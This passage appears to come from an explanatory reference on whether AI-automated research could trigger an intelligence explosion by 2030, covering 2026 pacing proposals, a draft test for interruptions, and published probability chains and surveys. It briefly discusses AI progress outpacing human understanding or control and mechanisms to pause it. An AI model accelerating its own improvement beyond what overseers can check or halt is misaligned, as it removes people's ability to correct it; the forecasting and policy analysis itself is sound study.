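Employees of leading AI companies raised this problem in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warns that AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but does not ask for a pause.

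On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

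The US government did not follow them. In late September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to an Associated Press report, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to the Axios column in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The column also quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

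In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that one proposal, aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule on itself, with an exception for safety and security research.

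A compulsory wait would lengthen each cycle. If each model takes three months to build, followed by a 90-day wait, only about two generations fit into a year. To supply the 15 doublings that the target claim requires from software, each generation would have to be about 180 times as efficient as the last, compared with about 20 times with a 14-day wait and 13 times with no wait. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the company could use its previous model for research during the wait.

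Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. The target claim might still come true under Amodei's rules, but it is very unlikely to under the agreement Lifland wants.

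Other proposals are less specific. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Neither proposal, as described by Ya Libnan, had become a binding rule.

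### Forecasts that assume nothing intervenes

Some forecasters, including Lifland and colleagues, now deliberately leave interruptions out of their forecasts. This helps anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, because they need to know what would happen if they didn't. It also avoids a problem with forecasts that influence policy. If a forecast persuades governments to act, the event it predicted may not happen, and the forecast will look wrong.

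Such a forecast covers at most the first four premises, so a reader still has to multiply it by the chance that nothing stops the process once it starts. The politics of 2026 are only a rough guide to that chance, because officials who refused to slow AI down then might react differently to a much faster and more alarming process.

### A test statement for the continuation premise

The pauses of 2026 were partial, so a test has to specify how much work must stop. An evaluator could count a day as interrupted if a developer used less than half of its usual research compute to make models more capable.

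The statement could then read: "After a leading developer passes the test for the automation premise, at least one developer that has passed it will, before the end of 2030, complete twelve months with no more than 60 interrupted days. Outside evaluators with access to computing records will count the days. It will count against the premise if decisions, laws or outside shocks interrupt every such developer for more than 180 days in each twelve-month period that ends by the end of 2030."

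Sixty days without progress would raise the required pace on the remaining days to about six times the old one, and 180 days to about ten times. The evaluators would also need to record the reason for each interruption. If a developer stopped because it had run out of useful experiments, that would be evidence against the returns or reach premise instead. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could collect these records, and doing so would also answer the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can check its dates.

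## Published estimates for the whole chain

Few people have published a probability for anything as specific as the target claim. Most published figures concern a different conclusion, allow more time, or cover only some of the five premises, so forecasts of 0.4% and 60% may be compatible.

### Nielsen's equation

*What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post that the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote around 2011, takes its three steps from Vinge. People build computers of at least human intelligence within, say, 100 years (A). Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence (B). The world then changes beyond recognition (C). Nielsen assumes that each event requires the one before it, which gives:

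P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

For each factor, he gives the range he thinks a reasonable person could defend and a narrower range for people with moderate views, rather than arguing for a single value.

| Factor | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 |
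| A transformed world, given self-improvement | 0.2–0.9 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Product | 0.002–0.73 | 0.012–0.51 |

Nielsen avoids extreme probabilities because he thinks nobody understands intelligence well enough to justify them. A person would need deep insight into how thought works to give human-level AI a probability of 0.01, and would have to rule out unknown obstacles and the collapse of civilisation to give it 0.99. He concludes that even a committed sceptic should put the probability of the singularity at about 1 in 500, which is too high to dismiss.

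A commenter objected that this method makes the answer depend on the number of steps. Nielsen replied that adding a step between B and C changes nothing, because the two new factors must multiply to the old one. That is true of the probabilities, but the commenter was criticising the rule for choosing them. If every uncertain step gets a range of 0.2 to 0.9, splitting the last step in two widens its range to between 0.04 and 0.81, without any new evidence about AI. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 for each of this reference's five premises would give an overall probability between 1 in 100,000 and 59%.

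Nielsen's first factor corresponds roughly to the automation premise but requires human-level AI in general. His second combines the speed-up and returns premises with part of the reach premise. His third goes beyond the target claim, which doesn't require a transformed world. He covers the continuation premise only through the chance that civilisation collapses, which is one of his reasons for keeping the first factor below 0.99. Because his deadline is a century away, his range provides very little information about 2030.

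Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2021) used only two links. He put the probability that AI would automate enough of science and technology to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If that happened, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that a radically different world would soon follow. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at least 5% for 2036, 25% for 2060 and 33% for 2100.

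### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known long chain is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, not the chance of an intelligence explosion. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

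| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
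| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is sensitive to moderate changes in the estimates. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps more than triples it, to 1.3%. Raising only the third step, from 16% to 50%, also brings it to about 1.3%. Halving the probability of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, gives 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that readers who substitute their own figures will find it difficult to get above 10%, and the last calculation shows how much more optimistic readers would have to be to do so.

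"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It denies neglecting alternative routes or failing to condition on earlier steps, which are two parts of the multiple-stage fallacy. As an example of such conditioning, its estimates assume that factories and power plants would be built much faster in a world on course for AGI than they would be otherwise.

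The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano still found the method unconvincing. His main objection is that many of the steps are difficulties that add up, rather than conditions that must all hold. If a project succeeds when the total of five independent scores is above average, its chance of success is 50%. Requiring every score to be above average would lower that to 1 in 32, or about 3%. Similarly, better algorithms could compensate for expensive chips. The robots an AI needs also depend on its abilities, since a very capable system could manage with existing machines.

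Sanders replied that he and his coauthor had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that their figures for wars and other shocks cover only events bad enough to delay AGI past 2043. But conditioning doesn't answer Christiano's objection. If cheap robots aren't strictly necessary, AGI could still arrive without them, and the product leaves out that probability even if every factor is conditioned correctly.

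The last five steps have a further problem. If the first five have all happened by 2043, no war or pandemic prevented them, so the probabilities of avoiding derailment should be close to 100%. Sanders accepted Christiano's reading that the figures for the first five steps assume no such disruptions. That makes the calculation coherent, but readers who substitute their own figures for those steps need to make the same assumption.

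Events up to late 2026 bear on some of the steps much more than others. Longer time horizons and the results in mathematics make the 60% for algorithms look low, although Patel still considers today's systems worse than people at almost everything. The second step remains open, since Reed and Davidson still disagree about whether AI can learn new jobs from little data. On cost, Kirgis and colleagues' GPT-5.6 agent spent $3,000 in just over two days, or about $60 an hour, but an hour of its running time isn't an hour of human-equivalent work. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are early examples of delays caused by AI itself, but a delay of weeks hardly matters for a 2043 deadline. These events provide little evidence about the steps involving robots, pandemics or depressions.

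The 0.4% also can't be used as the probability of the target claim. AI research needs no robots, and a developer could profitably pay far more than $25 an hour for a good automated researcher. The target claim relies mainly on software, so it doesn't need a massive expansion of chip production. Removing those three steps and leaving the other seven figures unchanged raises the product from 0.4% to 9%. The 9% would still be an estimate for AI by 2043, and it would include no factor for the speed-up or returns premises.

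### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the explosion argument since 2016. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. AI Impacts asks respondents how likely this argument is to be broadly correct.

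In 2016, 12% of respondents chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". About half gave the argument a probability above 40%. Thorstad notes that preliminary results from 2022 were similar. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and again found that a majority gave the argument about even odds or better.

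The question assumes the automation premise, in a stronger form that covers all research and development. It covers the next three premises together, requiring a larger speed-up than the target claim does but allowing up to five years to reach it. It leaves out the continuation premise. The word "could" also makes the answers hard to interpret, because a respondent might call the argument correct and still expect the loop to die out.

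Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. According to Thorstad, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance of following within two years. Much of the support for the argument therefore came from people who didn't expect an explosion of the kind Good described, or at least not a quick one.

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the year by which the surveyed researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

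The survey's date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The survey's designers say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and wording may explain part of it. Neither date is much evidence about the automation premise, which concerns a single kind of work.

The sample also has limits. The analysis included 1,580 of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited, all of whom had published at leading venues. The survey's designers think researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate METR's study and the other evidence from 2026.

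Interviews can show which premises people doubt, even without probabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Of the other five, two worked at big technology companies, two worked at non-profits and one was the founder of a start-up.

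Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven raised compute as a possible limit, which concerns the speed-up premise, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of those fifteen thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both.

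Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviews suggest several explanations. People in the companies had watched earlier objections fail. But believers are also more likely to join those companies, which have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics risk looking like cranks if they discuss an intelligence explosion. Some of these explanations support the company researchers' view and others weaken it, so the split alone isn't a reason to trust either group.

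The study can't show how common any of these views is, because Field and colleagues found many of the participants through their own contacts or through workshops and papers on related subjects. They also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, with each AI developing the next one faster and better. A person could expect such growth and still reject the target claim, because the definition doesn't include how much faster than today progress would be.

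Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% thought it would take between 3 and 25 years. The survey defined such AI as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then repeat the process with little human intervention. The answers depend heavily on how respondents interpret this definition, since people who agree about what Claude does at Anthropic could still disagree about whether it counts.

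### Models, dates and a joint warning

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* comes closest to estimating the middle of the chain. Assuming AI has fully automated AI research, they give a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% for more than ten years of progress. The target claim requires five years of progress, so their probability for it is presumably between the two, perhaps around 45%.

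The 45% figure covers the speed-up and returns premises and the part of the reach premise that concerns limits. It doesn't cover the spread of gains to work that is hard to check, and it assumes both automation and continuation. A reader who accepts the figure can multiply it by probabilities for those two assumptions. With 0.3 for automation in time and 0.8 for continuation, the result is 11%. Changing only the estimate of whether AI will soon be able to do the research, from 0.3 to 0.7, raises the result to 25%.

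The estimate depends partly on guesses about how far software can improve. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined, so measuring that rate would help most.

The AI Futures Project publishes dates instead of a probability for each premise. In December 2025 it used its model to forecast the full automation of coding in the early 2030s. In the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, the Project says the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 after all. A forecast that moves by several years within eleven months is very uncertain, even if each change was a reasonable response to new evidence.

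The group's dates since the summer of 2026 assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which removes the continuation premise. Suppose the group's median date is 2027. The probability of an explosion by the end of 2030 would then be above 50% if nobody intervened. Someone who saw a 60% chance that nothing would stop the process would reduce 50% to 30%. A single date also doesn't show how the group judges each of the first four premises, so a critic can't tell which one to dispute.

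*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives no numerical estimate. Chan and Winter wrote it with some of the most prominent people in the field, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as Davidson and Eth. According to *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), the paper describes one scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If those advances took ten weeks, progress would be about five times as fast as before, which would satisfy the target claim if that pace lasted for a year.

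Chan and colleagues call such an explosion far from certain and name several things that could prevent it. Difficulty in automating research would make the automation premise false, shortages of compute and slow training runs threaten the speed-up premise, and diminishing returns threaten the returns premise. They treat continuation as a matter of policy and ask for ways to pause or slow the process if necessary. They include people at leading companies and frequent critics of those companies, which shows that both groups take the argument seriously but not that they agree on how likely its conclusion is. Requiring such agreement might have made a paper with this many authors impossible.

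### How much of the disagreement is about AI

The table compares the estimates that include a number or a date.

| Estimate | Conclusion | Deadline | Premises it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | World changed beyond recognition | 100 years | All, in three steps | 0.2% to 73% |
| Cold Takes | Radically different world | Soon after 2060 | All, in two steps | At least 25% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI can do nearly all work at human cost | 2043 | Automation, reach, continuation | 0.4% |
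| AI Impacts, 2016 | Technology progresses over ten times faster | Five years after automation | Speed-up, returns, reach | About half say over 40% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Over three years of progress in one | None | Speed-up, returns, part of reach | About 60% |
| AI Futures Project | Intelligence explosion | None | First four | 2027 |

Several of these sources give the same people's answers to different questions, which shows roughly how much the choice of question affects the estimate. Karnofsky's probability for transformative AI rises about fivefold when the deadline moves from 2036 to 2060. Davidson and Houlden's estimate falls by two-thirds when the year has to contain ten years of progress instead of three. Leaving out a premise can have as large an effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five derailment steps multiply to 38%, so ignoring interruptions would have made their result 2.7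 times as high with no change in their beliefs. The largest effect comes from the three steps that the target claim doesn't need, which lower their result by a factor of 23.

Estimates can differ just as much when the question stays the same. Nielsen's moderate range runs from about 1% to 51% for one conclusion and one set of steps. Carlsmith and Soares used the same six premises about AI risk and arrived at 5% and 69%. Differences between the questions forecasters answer therefore don't fully explain why their estimates differ.

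The exchange between Sanders and Christiano shows why the two sources of disagreement are hard to separate. Sanders asked Christiano for his probabilities for the ten steps, and Christiano said he couldn't give any because he wasn't sure what the steps meant. They agreed that their biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. Christiano expected automated research to bring AGI much sooner, and Sanders said that slower self-improvement would lead to a world more like the one in the paper. That disagreement concerns the speed-up and returns premises, neither of which is among the ten steps.
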